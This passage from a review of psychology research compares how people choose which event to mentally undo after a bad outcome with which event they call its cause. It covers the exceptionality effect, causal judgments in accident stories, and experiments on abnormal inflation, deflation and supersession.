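| All 35 experiments | 0.60 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| Regret and other negative feelings | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Punishment of an offender | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
| Self-blame | 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.69 |
| Counterfactual thought | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| Compensation for a victim | 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.66 |
| 13 side-by-side studies | 1.98 (converted) | 1.57 to 2.38 |

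If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.60 means that about two times in three, a randomly chosen person who read about an exception would give a higher rating than one who read about a routine. With a g of 1.98, this would happen about nine times in ten.

The side-by-side figure probably greatly overestimates how strongly exceptions affect people. The two hitchhiker stories are identical except for the men's habits, so a participant who has to name one man can base the choice only on those habits. Someone who reads only about Mr. Jones may hardly think about his habits. In everyday life, people rarely compare two victims of the same misfortune who differ in only one respect.

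Converting the answers into an effect size is also a problem, because participants choose which of two people will feel more regret but don't say how much more. If everyone thought Mr. Jones would regret the ride very slightly more, 100% would choose him. Kutscher and Feldman's 92% converts to a d of 3.12, which is a very large effect but mainly reflects how widely people agree. The study design also matters for a related effect. In 1997, the psychologists Ahogni N'gbala and Nyla Branscombe found that people expected more regret after action than after inaction when they saw both cases together, but the difference was much weaker when each person saw only one.

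The experiments give a more realistic estimate, and selective publication does not seem to explain it. Five unpublished experiments had almost the same average effect as the 30 published ones (0.61 against 0.60). One statistical test suggested that some studies with weak results were missing, but most of the corrected estimates stayed between 0.55 and 0.60. The average of 0.60 covers effects that varied a good deal from study to study.

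The estimate for counterfactual thought matters most for norm theory, because the theory says that exceptions cause regret by bringing better alternatives to mind. Fillon and colleagues point out that if this were the whole explanation, exceptions should affect counterfactual thought at least as strongly as regret. The estimated effect was instead smaller for counterfactual thought (0.39) than for regret (0.66). But only five experiments measured counterfactual thought, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely, so the result reflects a lack of evidence more than it refutes the theory.

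Fillon and colleagues also expected stricter routines to produce a stronger effect, since breaking a habit that someone always follows should seem more abnormal than breaking one they often follow. They found no such difference. The estimated effect was slightly weaker for strict routines, though only five results involved them. The experiments therefore show that people respond to a departure from habit, but not that they respond more strongly when the habit was more regular.

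### When people undo something ordinary

When people imagine how an outcome could have been different, they sometimes change ordinary events rather than unusual ones. In a 1989 study by the psychologists Igor Gavanski and Gary Wells, participants imagined changes to a story that would alter a student's exam result. The result was surprising for that student in some versions and expected in others. The story included unusual events, such as the sudden illness of the student's mother, and ordinary ones, such as the student's normal nerves before an exam. According to Xie and Beck (2022), in *The Bidirectional Relation Between Counterfactual Thinking and Closeness, Controllability, and Exceptionality*, participants favoured changing the unusual events only when the result was unusual, and turned to ordinary events when it was ordinary.

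So participants seem to have matched the kind of event they changed to the kind of outcome they wanted to undo. This limits what we can conclude from the accident story, because a fatal crash is an exceptional outcome. The evidence on regret is less clear. Fillon and colleagues found no sign that the exceptionality effect depends on how rare the outcome is, but they note that studies of rare outcomes tended to use different measures from studies of common ones.

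Whether an event was good or bad may matter more than whether it was unusual. *Counterfactual processing and the correspondence between events and outcomes* (1992) tested the two against each other in a story given to 60 undergraduates. On average, the students were almost four times as likely to undo the outcome on the basis of value as on the basis of normality. The card game, in which people improved the losing hand, also suggests this. In the accident story, Mr. Jones would have survived on his usual road, so the same change both restored the norm and improved the outcome.

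Control also affects which events people undo. Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo (1991) wrote a story about a man who gets home late and finds his wife dying of a heart attack. Several things had delayed him, including a flock of sheep blocking the road and his own decision to stop at a bar for a drink. Participants mainly undid the decision to stop for a drink. They did so even when he habitually stopped at the bar, so they were willing to replace a routine with an exception if he could have changed the routine.

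Mr. Jones controlled both his route and his departure time, so this controllability effect does not explain why students' choice between the two depended on which was unusual. But it could help explain why so few of them removed the truck driver.

The robbery replication also partly separates control from exceptionality. The victim whose regular store was closed had less choice about going elsewhere, but participants still expected him to feel more regret than the man at his regular store (d = 0.36 and 0.35). They expected even more regret from the man who had wanted a change of pace (0.60 and 0.75), although the difference between him and the man whose store was closed was statistically significant only in the second half of the sample.

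McCloy and Byrne (2000), in *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events*, found that when participants imagined changing actions within someone's control, they changed inappropriate actions more than appropriate ones. The alternatives that come to mind therefore depend on what a person should have done as well as what that person usually does.

Nearly all of these participants were reading about someone else. *Post-decisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (Girotto and colleagues, 2007) compared readers with people who had made the same choice and suffered the same bad outcome. In eight studies, readers imagined undoing the character's decision to take on a particular problem, while people who had made that decision themselves imagined changing features of the problem. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, treats this as a reason to doubt that findings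 from short stories apply to how people think about their own lives. What students expect a grieving family to say may therefore differ from what the family thinks.

### Hearing "if only"

If people expect one another to undo exceptions, they should also be able to infer an exception from an "if only". Xie and Beck tested this with a version of the accident story that left out which route each driver had taken. In their study, 120 British psychology students read about two men who had each had an accident on the way home, along with a comment from each man's wife. One wife talked about how things might have been different, and the other only described what had happened. The students chose which man was more likely to have driven home by an exceptional route.

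Of the 120 students, 85 (71%) chose the man whose wife had imagined an alternative. They included 36 of the 56 students who read one such statement from her and 49 of the 64 who read several, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The students drew an even stronger inference about control. In another experiment, 47 of 49 students thought that the man who talked about what might have been was delayed because he had decided to go to a bar, and that the man who only described events was held up by sheep.

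Both experiments used the side-by-side design, which probably made the inference look stronger than it would be in ordinary conversation. When Xie and Beck asked about a near miss without a second person for comparison, students no longer consistently inferred from "if only" that it had been close. They did not test exceptions without a second person.

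## Is the event people undo the one they call the cause?

The event people undo when they think "if only" may not be the one they call the cause. Someone caught in the rain may think "if only I had brought my umbrella" and still say that the rain made them wet.

Writers on causation have understandably moved from judgments about which event people undo to judgments about which event they call the cause. Mr. Jones's unusual route passes the but-for test, and Kahneman and Miller also connected causes directly with norms. They held that a cause need not be rare but cannot be the value people assume by default. For example, people might explain how someone drives by saying that the driver is young, old or female, because the driver they picture by default is a middle-aged man. If the same norms guide both judgments, people should call the unusual route a cause of Mr. Jones's death.

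But the teenager's driving and the stop at the amber light pass the but-for test too. People have to choose among several such events, and they may choose differently when they imagine how an accident could have been avoided than when they explain why it happened. To find out, researchers had to ask people both questions about the same story.

### The allergic diner and the taxi

Wells and Gavanski (1989), in *Mental simulation of causality*, argued that people judge the causal role of an event by imagining alternatives to it. In one of their stories, a woman dies of an allergic reaction to an ingredient in a dish her boss ordered for her. The boss had considered another dish, which was safe in one version of the story and contained the same ingredient in the other. Participants judged the boss's choice to be more of a cause of her death when the other dish would have been safe.

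In another story, a taxi driver refuses to take a couple to a restaurant, so they drive themselves. A bridge on the way has collapsed, and they drive off it and die. In one version the taxi crossed safely before the collapse, and in the other it went off the bridge too. Participants rated the refusal as more of a cause when taking the taxi would have saved the couple. Their ratings for that version were even higher if they had first listed ways to avoid the deaths, which suggests that thinking about alternatives can raise a causal rating.

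Both stories support a link between causes and counterfactuals, but neither is evidence about statistical norms, because Wells and Gavanski varied whether the alternative would have changed the outcome, not how often the boss ordered that dish or the driver turned people away.

Wells and Gavanski also chose which event participants rated. In 1995, N'gbala and Branscombe used the taxi story again and compared the event participants undid with the one they rated as the more important cause. Participants tended to undo the deaths by changing the driver's decision, but they rated the collapse of the bridge as the more important cause. This is compatible with Wells and Gavanski's result, since the driver's refusal could gain importance as a cause and still rank below the collapse.

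### Asking three questions about one accident

In *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability*, Mandel and Lehman (1996) ran three experiments with stories about accidents, comparing people's thoughts about how the outcome might have been different, what caused it and how someone might have prevented it. In one story, which closely resembles that of Mr. Jones, a reckless driver crashes into a man who is driving home by an unusual route. Participants tended to focus on the victim's choice of route in their "if only" thoughts and on the other driver in their causal explanations. Across the experiments, "if only" thoughts overlapped mainly with ideas about prevention.

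Mandel and Lehman's third experiment is the most direct evidence against a close link between undoing an event and judging it the cause. They varied how easily participants could imagine alternatives to the events. This changed what participants undid but had no reliable effect on what they called the cause. If people chose causes by mentally undoing events, both answers should have changed.

The order of events in these stories might explain some of the difference, though. The victim's decision came first and the other driver's behaviour came last. Other experiments suggest that people tend to undo the first event in a causal chain, and that they favour causes close to the outcome.

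An experiment with 156 students at the University of Dublin partly dealt with this problem. In every version, Mr. Jones left at an unusual time and took an unusual route, and the researchers varied which the students read about first. The students rated six possible causes from 0 to 8 and listed four "if only" thoughts.

| Event | Average causal rating | Share of first "if only" thoughts |
|---|---|---|
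| The other driver's behaviour | 6.07 | 26% |
| Mr. Jones's route | 4.46 | 30% |
| Mr. Jones's departure time | 3.75 | 25% |
| His wife's illness | 3.29 | 7% |
| The weather | 3.23 | 2% |
| Mr. Jones's own driving | 2.52 | 6% |

The remaining 4% of first thoughts were about something else. The other driver was clearly the leading cause, but students were no more likely to undo his behaviour than the route or the departure time. The 26% for his behaviour is close to the 24% who removed the truck driver in Kahneman and Tversky's study, so Kahneman and Tversky's guess that people would see the driver as the cause looks right.

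The two columns are somewhat related, however. The route and the departure time ranked second and third as causes, ahead of the illness and the weather, which few students undid. The columns differ mainly on the other driver. His behaviour came last in every version of the story, so this experiment can't rule out order as an explanation for his high rating.

The researchers also told students whether the time or the route had made an accident more likely, and which of the two Mr. Jones had more control over. Of the students who rated either the time or the route as more causal, 63% favoured the one that had raised the risk, but only 38% favoured the one he controlled more. In their "if only" thoughts, 57% changed the riskier event first and 57% changed the more controllable one first, but both majorities were small enough to be due to chance.

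### Preventing and predicting

Mandel and Lehman explain the separation by the uses of the two judgments. "If only" thoughts help people see how to prevent an outcome, so people look for something controllable. Causal judgments help people predict outcomes, so people look for something that covaries with the outcome. An event covaries with an outcome if the outcome is more likely when the event happens than when it doesn't. A simple measure is

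ΔP = P(outcome | event) − P(outcome | no event),

where P(outcome | event) is the probability of the outcome given the event.

Suppose that one drive home in 100,000 ends in a crash on either road, but that the rate rises to one in 1,000 when a drugged driver is speeding nearby. ΔP is then 0.00099 for the drugged driver and zero for the shore road, so knowing which road Mr. Jones took would not help anyone predict a crash. But on the day of the accident, taking his usual road would almost certainly have saved him.

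The same example raises a difficulty for the explanation, because if both roads are equally safe, keeping to the usual one will not prevent future accidents. People who think "if only" may identify what would have prevented this accident without learning how to avoid the next one.

N'gbala and Branscombe instead proposed that people call something a cause when it was sufficient for the outcome, and undo something that was necessary for it. But the bridge's collapse was also necessary for the couple's deaths, so necessity alone cannot explain why participants changed the taxi driver's decision instead. In 2003, Mandel published a theory that put more weight on sufficiency. Under this theory, people name as the cause something sufficient to produce the outcome as it actually happened, while their "if only" thoughts focus on something whose change would have been sufficient to prevent that outcome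 or a similar one.

A covariation account can still include a role for imagined alternatives. Mandel and Spellman, in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, suggest that counterfactual thinking may change how probable people believe the alternatives were, and therefore whether they think a cause and its effect covary. The taxi story illustrates how this could work. The couple died after the refusal, so the first probability in ΔP, that of death given the refusal, is 1. The probability of death without the refusal is 0 if the taxi crossed safely and 1 if it also fell, so ΔP is 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. The refusal should therefore seem more of a cause when the taxi crossed safely, as Wells and Gavanski found.

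This calculation covers only one evening. If the taxi crossed safely, the bridge's collapse also has a ΔP of 1 for that evening. To explain why people rate the collapse higher, the account has to include a wider set of occasions, on most of which a refused taxi ride harms nobody. It then needs a rule for deciding which occasions count.

The connection between the two judgments also matters in court. Spellman and Kincannon (2001), in *The Relation Between Counterfactual (“But For”) and Causal Reasoning*, considered its implications for jurors. A juror who starts with an "if only" thought rather than the defendant's act may settle on something the victim did, such as taking the shore road.

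### Does thinking "if only" change the causal judgment?

Wells and Gavanski's participants rated the taxi driver's refusal as more causal after listing alternatives. But listing alternatives also makes people think harder about the driver, which alone might raise the rating. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, therefore compared counterfactual thinking with factual thinking about the same person.

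In the first experiment, 192 students recalled a significant conflict with someone. Some thought counterfactually, naming something that they or the other person could have done to make things turn out better. The rest thought factually, naming something that one of them had done to bring about the outcome. They then rated how far that person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it. Mandel averaged the four ratings and found no reliable overall difference between the two groups. Among the 69 students whose conflict had begun within the past month, factual thinking led to higher ratings.

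Mandel ran two more experiments. One added positive experiences and a group that was not told to think either counterfactually or factually, and the other distinguished acts from omissions. The effects of the two kinds of thinking again did not reliably differ. Mandel's explanation is that they are often different wordings of roughly the same thought. "If only I hadn't left work late, I would have avoided the accident" means much the same as "given that I left work late, I was caught in the accident".

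These experiments are evidence against the idea that "if only" thoughts have a special power to change causal judgments. They don't show that people judge causes without considering what would have happened otherwise, because a student who thinks of something she did "that led to" a quarrel has already picked an act she believes made a difference.

The psychologist Elizabeth Gilbert describes opposing evidence from a study about a car's brakes. People gave someone a larger causal role if that person had relevant knowledge, but this effect was weaker when the researchers removed an obvious way things could have gone differently. Gilbert and her colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge raises causal ratings partly through counterfactual thinking. If they are right, thoughts about prevention do affect causal judgments, even though the event people would undo is not always the one they call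 the cause.

### What people think of without being asked

The psychologists Neal Roese and James Olson pointed out in 1997 that asking how something could have been different may itself direct people towards personal choices. A question about causes may suggest a wider search. The answers could then differ because of what participants think the researcher wants.

One way around this problem is to ask participants neither what caused the outcome nor what they would undo. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, describes a study in which 248 participants imagined moving to a new town and trying to make friends, then wrote a diary entry about these fictional events. They wrote 402 causal explanations and 197 counterfactual thoughts. Participants averaged 1.1 counterfactual thoughts when the character had controlled the events before the outcome and 0.5 when the character had not, but the average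 number of causal explanations hardly changed (1.7 and 1.6).

A second diary experiment, with 84 students, varied whether the events leading to a bad outcome were usual or unusual for the character. The students wrote 68 causal explanations when the events were unusual and 42 when they were usual. They wrote 15 counterfactual thoughts when the events were unusual and 23 when they were usual, a difference that could be due to chance. So unusual events prompted more explanation but no more undoing, which is surprising because people readily undo such events when asked. Part of the reason may be that the character controlled none of the events, which included a migraine and a lack of money. This experiment also measured how often people think "if only", whereas the Mr. Jones experiment looked at what they change when they do.

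If people rarely produce counterfactual thoughts unprompted, they may not need them to judge causes. Marlys Lipe (1991) found that people considered counterfactual information useful for assessing a possible cause, but that only 1% of the questions they came up with themselves were counterfactual. Roese and Olson found that checking a counterfactual statement made people quicker to check a related causal one, but not the other way round. They concluded that people do not usually think of counterfactuals when they think about causes.

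Other findings suggest that whether people undo the event they call the cause depends on the question they are asked. In a study reported in *Thinking Structurally* (Amemiya, Mortenson and colleagues, 2022), adolescents discussed how important Hitler was for the Nazis' rise to power, and 82% made at least one counterfactual statement without prompting. Some said that the Nazis would not have seized power without him, and others that someone else could have taken his place. Imagining Hitler's absence is a natural way to answer this question because it names him as the single candidate, whereas an open question about causes names no one.

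People may also imagine alternatives without putting them into words. Written stories often state what would have happened otherwise, as *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) notes, so they are poorly suited to detecting this. Readers of the taxi story, for example, learn whether the taxi crossed the bridge. *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning* (Krasich, O'Neill and DeBrigard, 2022) used eye movements instead. When participants thought back to what had caused an outcome, their eyes moved in ways consistent with imagining counterfactual possibilities. This is evidence that people imagine what would have happened without a candidate cause, but not that they choose the candidate by asking what they would most readily undo.

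### Causes and enabling conditions

Byrne argues that both judgments rely on counterfactual possibilities, but that people use different cues to select from them. To explain what happened, people look for a strong cause that covaries with the outcome, but to explain what could have happened instead, they look for whatever they can most easily change, which is often an enabling condition. Byrne applies this to an accident like Mr. Jones's, in which people call the drunk driver the cause but undo the choice of route.

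Frosch, Cowley-Cunningham and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *Causes, Enablers and the Law*, use possibilities to distinguish causes from enabling conditions. They define an enabling condition as necessary for the outcome, and a cause as sufficient for it if the enabling condition is present and nothing interferes. In one of their stories, Mary's action makes it possible for Laura's action to cause a fire. They report three experiments in which people told causes and enabling conditions apart in short descriptions of wrongful outcomes. By their account, this can be difficult because people tend to think of the one possibility in which the enabler, the cause and the outcome all occur.

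The definition doesn't settle which is which in Mr. Jones's accident. The crash needed both the speeding truck and his presence at the intersection, and each was sufficient given the other, so their roles could be swapped, as with the match and the oxygen. People have to draw on something else, such as their knowledge that drugged drivers cause crashes on many roads.

Some philosophers and psychologists respond by accepting more than one kind of causation. On this pluralist view, people identify some causes by the difference they make and others by a transfer of energy or force, as when one vehicle strikes another. Byrne rejects this explanation of the accident judgments because the different cues are enough to account for them. A further experiment supports her, since people still undid one event and called another the cause when there was no collision.

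In this experiment, a friend can win some chocolates by doing a multiplication sum in her head in 30 seconds. She picks one of two sealed envelopes, gets the harder sum and fails to solve it. Participants gave the best explanation she could offer for failing. When the explanation began "it wouldn't have happened if", they tended to say that she could have chosen the other envelope. When it began "it happened because", they mentioned things outside her control, such as the time limit or the lack of pen and paper, as often as things within it. Both groups were asked for an explanation, so the difference does not depend on asking one group for a wish instead.

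The choice of envelope also shows that people can undo one event and call another the cause even when the event they undo isn't unusual. Neither envelope was the normal one to pick, but she made the choice and had an obvious alternative. A driver who takes an unusual route also makes a choice with an obvious alternative, the usual road. People may therefore undo that choice for reasons that have little to do with how they select causes.

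The claim that people name the event they would first undo as the cause is therefore false for some of the stories that inspired it. The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that people treat an event as more of a cause when they believe the outcome would have been different without it. Byrne cites a study about a runner who narrowly loses a race because of the side effects of a legal painkiller. Participants gave the painkiller a larger causal role when an alternative without side effects was available, and a smaller role when the alternative had the same side effects. As in the taxi story, the researchers changed what the alternative would have led to. To test whether rarity also matters, researchers must keep the alternative's result the same in every version and change only how often the event occurs.

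## Does making an event rarer make it seem more of a cause?

When researchers varied only how often an event occurs, people rated a rarer event as more of a cause if it was necessary for the outcome, and as less of a cause if something else would have been enough to produce it. The ratings also depended on how rare the other events were, sometimes more than on the event's own rarity.

### Frequency as a standard of comparison

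In 1986, the psychologists Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski proposed the abnormal conditions focus model, which uses Hart and Honoré's idea of a cause as an abnormal condition to explain how people account for one another's behaviour. Suppose Rosa laughs at a comedian and someone asks why. Harold Kelley had argued in the 1960s that people answer such questions by considering whether others laughed at the comedian (consensus), whether Rosa laughs at other comedians (distinctiveness), and whether she has laughed at this one before (consistency).

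Hilton and Slugoski proposed that people use this information to decide what is normal, and then look for the cause in whatever was abnormal. If hardly anyone else laughed, Rosa is unusual, so people look for the cause in her. If she hardly ever laughs at comedians, this comedian is the unusual one. If she has often seen him without laughing, something about this evening must have been different.

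In this example, however, the fact that nobody else laughed both makes Rosa unusual and is evidence that something about her produced the laughter. People may therefore be using the frequencies to discover what the causes are, rather than to choose among causes they already know. Later researchers addressed this by telling participants exactly how the outcome depended on each event, so that the frequencies gave them no further information about that dependence.

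### Two committees and a computer

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, used a story about Professor Smith, who applies to her university for new computers. Her application goes to an IT committee and a budget committee. In some versions both committees have to approve it, and in others either one is enough. The versions also differ in whether the budget committee almost always or almost never approves applications. In every version, both committees approve this application and Professor Smith gets her computers. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the budget committee had caused this.

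The committee story was one of four with the same structure, and each participant read one version of one story. Icard and colleagues recruited 480 people and excluded 110 who got a question about the story wrong. The ratings below are averages across all four stories.

| | Event was unusual | Event was usual |
|---|---|---|
| Both events needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Either event enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

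When both events were needed, people rated the unusual one a point higher, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal inflation. When either event was enough, they rated the unusual one about 0.8 points lower, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal deflation. The differences correspond to a Cohen's d of about 0.6 and 0.4, and neither varied reliably from story to story.

The rule made almost no difference to the usual event, which scored 4.58 when it was necessary and 4.67 when it wasn't. Under the but-for test, the usual event is a cause only in the first case, because in the second Professor Smith would have got her computers without the budget committee. Only the unusual event's rating fell when it wasn't necessary.

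Researchers had often reported inflation, but deflation was a new finding, which Icard and colleagues had predicted from a model of how people imagine alternatives. Deflation is hard to reconcile with Lipton's suggestion that people pick causes that are news to the listener. An approval from a committee that almost never approves anything is news under either rule, so if people simply preferred to mention news, they should have favoured the unusual approval under both.

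### When another event was the unlikely one

A cause can also seem less important because something else was unusual. In *Carter v. Towne*, an American case from 1870, the defendant had sold gunpowder to a child. The child's mother and aunt hid it where they knew the child could reach it, and the child was injured. The court held that the seller was not the cause of the injury, because the mother and aunt had been negligent. Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues (2015) begin *Causal superseding* with this case and call the effect causal superseding, or supersession.

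The two women had acted wrongly, so their case doesn't test the effect of frequency. Kominsky and colleagues tested it with a board game in which Alex flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. In one version, Alex wins only if the coin comes up heads and the dice total more than 2, which happens on 35 of 36 rolls. In another, the dice have to total more than 11, which happens on 1 of 36 rolls. Alex gets heads and rolls a 12 in both versions, so the same events occur in each. Other participants read versions in which either the coin or the dice would be enough to win. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, Kominsky and colleagues had 107 participants, who rated how much they agreed that Alex won because of the coin flip.

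| | Dice likely to succeed | Dice unlikely to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 5.19 | 2.88 |
| Either enough | 4.27 | 4.46 |

When Alex needed both the coin flip and the dice roll to succeed, participants rated the coin flip 2.3 points lower as a cause if the dice roll was unlikely to succeed. This effect is very large (d = 1.70), even though the coin always had a 50% chance of landing heads. When either one was enough, the difference was far from statistically significant.

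Earlier studies had found that people will hold several contributors fully responsible for the same outcome. Kominsky and colleagues therefore reject the idea that people divide a fixed amount of causality, so that the coin must lose whatever the dice gain.

Covariation is a better rival explanation. When Alex needs both the coin and the dice to succeed, heads raises the chance of winning from 0 to 35 in 36 if the dice target is easy, but only to 1 in 36 if it is hard. Someone who rated the coin by ΔP, the difference an event makes to the probability of the outcome, would therefore show supersession without considering what was normal. But when either success is enough, ΔP predicts a large difference in the opposite direction, because heads adds 1 in 36 to the chance of winning in the easy game and 35 in 36 in the hard one. The ratings for those versions, 4.27 and 4.46, hardly differ. Only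 about 50 people read them, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, though probably not one that large.

Supersession may also be related to mutability, which is how easily people can imagine a factor having been different. In 2000, the psychologists Ann McGill and Ann Tenbrunsel found that people rated one factor as a weaker cause when another factor was more mutable, if that other factor was likely to produce the outcome. If it was unlikely to, people rated the first factor as a stronger cause when the other was more mutable.

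### A hundred versions of one game

The experiments with committees and dice compared only very common events with very rare ones. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) also tested events between these extremes, using a casino game. Joe reaches blindly into two boxes and draws one ball from each. He wins a dollar if he gets a green ball from the left box and a blue one from the right. He gets both and wins. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that Joe's first choice, the green ball, caused him to win the dollar.

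A picture showed what percentage of the balls in the left box were green and what percentage in the right box were blue. Each percentage varied independently across ten values from 10% to 100%, which made 100 versions of the game. The 999 participants each saw up to five versions and gave 4,964 ratings, about 50 per version.

Morris and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the green ball's rating fell by about 0.02 for every ten-point rise in its own probability (abnormal inflation) and rose by about 0.03 for every ten-point rise in the blue ball's probability (supersession). Both results held when the researchers used only each person's first rating, so seeing several versions in a row did not cause them.

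The effect of rarity was uneven, which these averages don't show. As the green ball's probability rose from 30% to 80%, its rating fell by only 0.007 for every ten percentage points, a total of less than a third of a point on the original nine-point scale. Much of the overall effect came from the extremes, especially the step from 90% to 100%.

Morris and colleagues measured that step by fitting a straight line to the ratings from the other versions and extending it to 100%. They did the same in a second experiment, in which Joe wins if he draws a green ball or a blue one.

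| Version | Rating predicted from the line | Actual average rating of the green ball |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, green certain | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Both needed, blue certain | 0.53 to 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Either enough, blue certain | 0.67 to 0.70 | 0.64 |

When Joe needed both balls and every ball in the left box was green, people rated the green ball much lower than the line predicted. When every ball in the right box was blue, they rated the green ball much higher than the line predicted. In the example of the match and the ever-present oxygen, the oxygen is also always there, so frequency has an unusually strong effect. The example therefore exaggerates how much people care whether an event happens 40% or 70% of the time.

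Certainty also removed the other effects. If Joe was sure to draw a blue ball, the green ball's rating was about the same whether its chance was 10% or 90%, and dropped only when green was certain too. This makes some sense, since with a blue ball guaranteed, the game depends only on the green one, which leaves little choice of cause. If Joe was sure to draw a green ball, the probability of a blue one made no clear difference to green's rating.

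Morris and colleagues considered two explanations for the jumps. The first is Cheng and Novick's view that people treat an ever-present factor as an enabling condition rather than a cause. But people still gave the green ball an average rating of 0.27, not zero, when it was certain, and they rated events that were certain to happen highly when either ball was enough. The second is that people give extra weight to the step from nearly certain to certain in all kinds of decisions, as Kahneman and Tversky had found in choices between gambles. Neither explanation easily accounts for why the probability of one ball stopped mattering when the other was certain.

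The two probabilities had largely separate effects, except near certainty. The results seem to differ when people break norms. In *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession*, a study with 1,008 participants, breaking a norm raised an agent's causal rating more if the other necessary agent had also broken one.

Participants also disagreed more strongly than the smooth averages suggest. About 70% of the averages in the first experiment fell between 4 and 6 on the original scale, but only 20% of the individual ratings did. Many participants must have clearly agreed or clearly disagreed that the green ball caused the win. The averages might therefore rise gradually because more people switch from no to yes as the ball becomes rarer, not because each person judges causation in fine degrees.

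### When either ball was enough

In the second experiment, 1,013 participants gave 5,039 ratings. The green ball's average rating was around 0.7, higher than in most versions of the first experiment, even though Joe would have won without it. People were evidently willing to call an event a cause because it was enough to produce the outcome.

Morris and colleagues found abnormal deflation again. The green ball's rating rose fairly linearly, by about 0.01 for every ten-point rise in its own probability, with no jump when drawing it became certain. The effect disappeared when Joe was certain to draw a blue ball.

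Morris and colleagues also found that the green ball's rating fell slightly, by about 0.005, for every ten-point rise in the probability of the blue ball. Kominsky and colleagues had not found this effect. Morris and colleagues call it reverse supersession because in the first experiment the green ball's rating fell when the alternative was rare, not when it was common. (Their summary table reverses the direction of both supersession effects, but their text and statistics agree with each other.) Most of the reverse effect came from versions in which the blue ball was certain. Without them, it was tiny but still statistically significant.

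The results agree with those from the earlier stories more closely than the different materials might suggest. The table shows the change in ratings between the rarest and most common versions, as a share of the whole scale. The figures for the boxes are approximate because they come from rounded slopes.

| Effect | Committee and dice experiments | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal inflation | 0.2 | 0.2 |
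| Abnormal deflation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Supersession | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Reverse supersession | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.05 |

Supersession is the largest effect in both columns. When two events were both necessary, people's rating of one depended more on the other's rarity than on its own. The last row suggests that Kominsky and colleagues may have found no reverse supersession because it was too small for them to detect.

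### Balls that usually get through

A committee that approves an unusual request might seem to deserve credit, and even Joe makes a kind of choice. People's answers could reflect how they think about other people, or how they interpret the question, instead of how they think about causes. Gerstenberg and Icard (2020) tested this possibility in *Expectations affect physical causation judgments*, using animations of physical events without people.

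Two balls moved towards possible obstructions. One got through 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time. Depending on the rule, the outcome occurred if both balls got through, if at least one did, or if exactly one did. In the final trial, either both balls got through or both were blocked, and participants chose which ball caused what happened.

Gerstenberg and Icard's analysis, *Read and structure data*, gives the results for 50 people in each condition. The results are easier to follow if the conditions are sorted by whether each event was necessary for the outcome. For example, when two balls are blocked and one success would have been enough, both blockages were necessary for the failure.

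| Rule | What happened | Needed for the result | Chose the ball that behaved unusually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must get through | Both got through | Both events | 96% |
| Exactly one must get through | Both got through | Both events | 94% |
| One is enough | Both blocked | Both events | 88% |
| Exactly one must get through | Both blocked | Both events | 92% |
| One is enough | Both got through | Either event | 22% |
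| Both must get through | Both blocked | Either event | 46% |

In all four conditions where both events were necessary, nearly everyone chose the ball that had behaved unusually, whether it had gotten through or been blocked. When either success would have been enough, 78% chose the ball that usually got through, as abnormal deflation predicts. But when either blockage would have been enough, people split almost evenly, which is the clearest failure of abnormal deflation in these experiments.

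The percentages are high partly because of the method. Gerstenberg and Icard kept only participants who got at least 28 of 30 practice questions right, had a correct sense of how often each ball got through, and knew what would have happened otherwise. Participants also had to choose one ball, which can exaggerate a slight preference, as in the hitchhiker problem.

A forced choice also cannot separate inflation from supersession. People might choose the unusual ball because its rarity makes it seem more of a cause (inflation) or makes the other ball seem less of one (supersession). Kominsky and colleagues make this point about an earlier forced-choice study. Only ratings of a single event, like those for the coin or the green ball, can distinguish the two effects.

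### How well the effects replicate

*Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (Ozdemir and Walker, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with new materials. In the first two, participants watched star-shaped objects that sometimes spun when switched on. Two stars then went on a music box that needed either both stars or just one to spin before it would play. In the third experiment, fans pushed balls towards a red ball that had to reach a goal. Participants learned the frequencies by watching each object four times.

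| Experiment | Adults | Both needed: chose the unusual event | Either enough: chose the usual event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, one fully predictable | 51 | 78% | 79% |
| Stars, neither fully predictable | 55 | 67% | 86% |
| Fans, one fully predictable | 73 | 71% | 79% |

All of these percentages differ reliably from an even split except the 67%, which narrowly misses (p = 0.06). It comes from the only experiment in which no object always worked or always failed. The groups are small, so the lower figure may be due to chance, but the two-box ratings also give reason to expect a weaker effect when no outcome is certain.

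Abnormal inflation is the best supported of the effects. Researchers have found it in ratings and choices, with stories, animations and games of chance, although it is weak among events of middling frequency. Deflation is smaller but has also appeared in each of these settings. It was clearly absent in only one case, which involved two blocked balls. Ozdemir and Walker tested similar cases, in which neither object worked and either failure was enough to prevent the outcome. Adults' choices did not differ reliably between those cases and the ones in which both objects worked, so the absence of deflation with the blocked balls may not be general.

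Fewer studies have tested supersession with frequencies alone, but it was large in both the dice game and the two-box game. Whether it reverses when either event is enough is much less certain. The evidence for a reversal comes from a single experiment with over 5,000 ratings, and the effect was so small that it would make little difference to ordinary judgments about causes.

### Children choose the usual cause

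Ozdemir and Walker gave the same tasks to children aged five to seven, 32 in each experiment. In the two experiments with stars, 31 and 30 children chose the usual event, whichever rule applied. When the box played, they chose the star that usually spun, and when it did not play, they chose the star that usually failed to spin. The children may simply have matched a reliable object to a success and an unreliable one to a failure.

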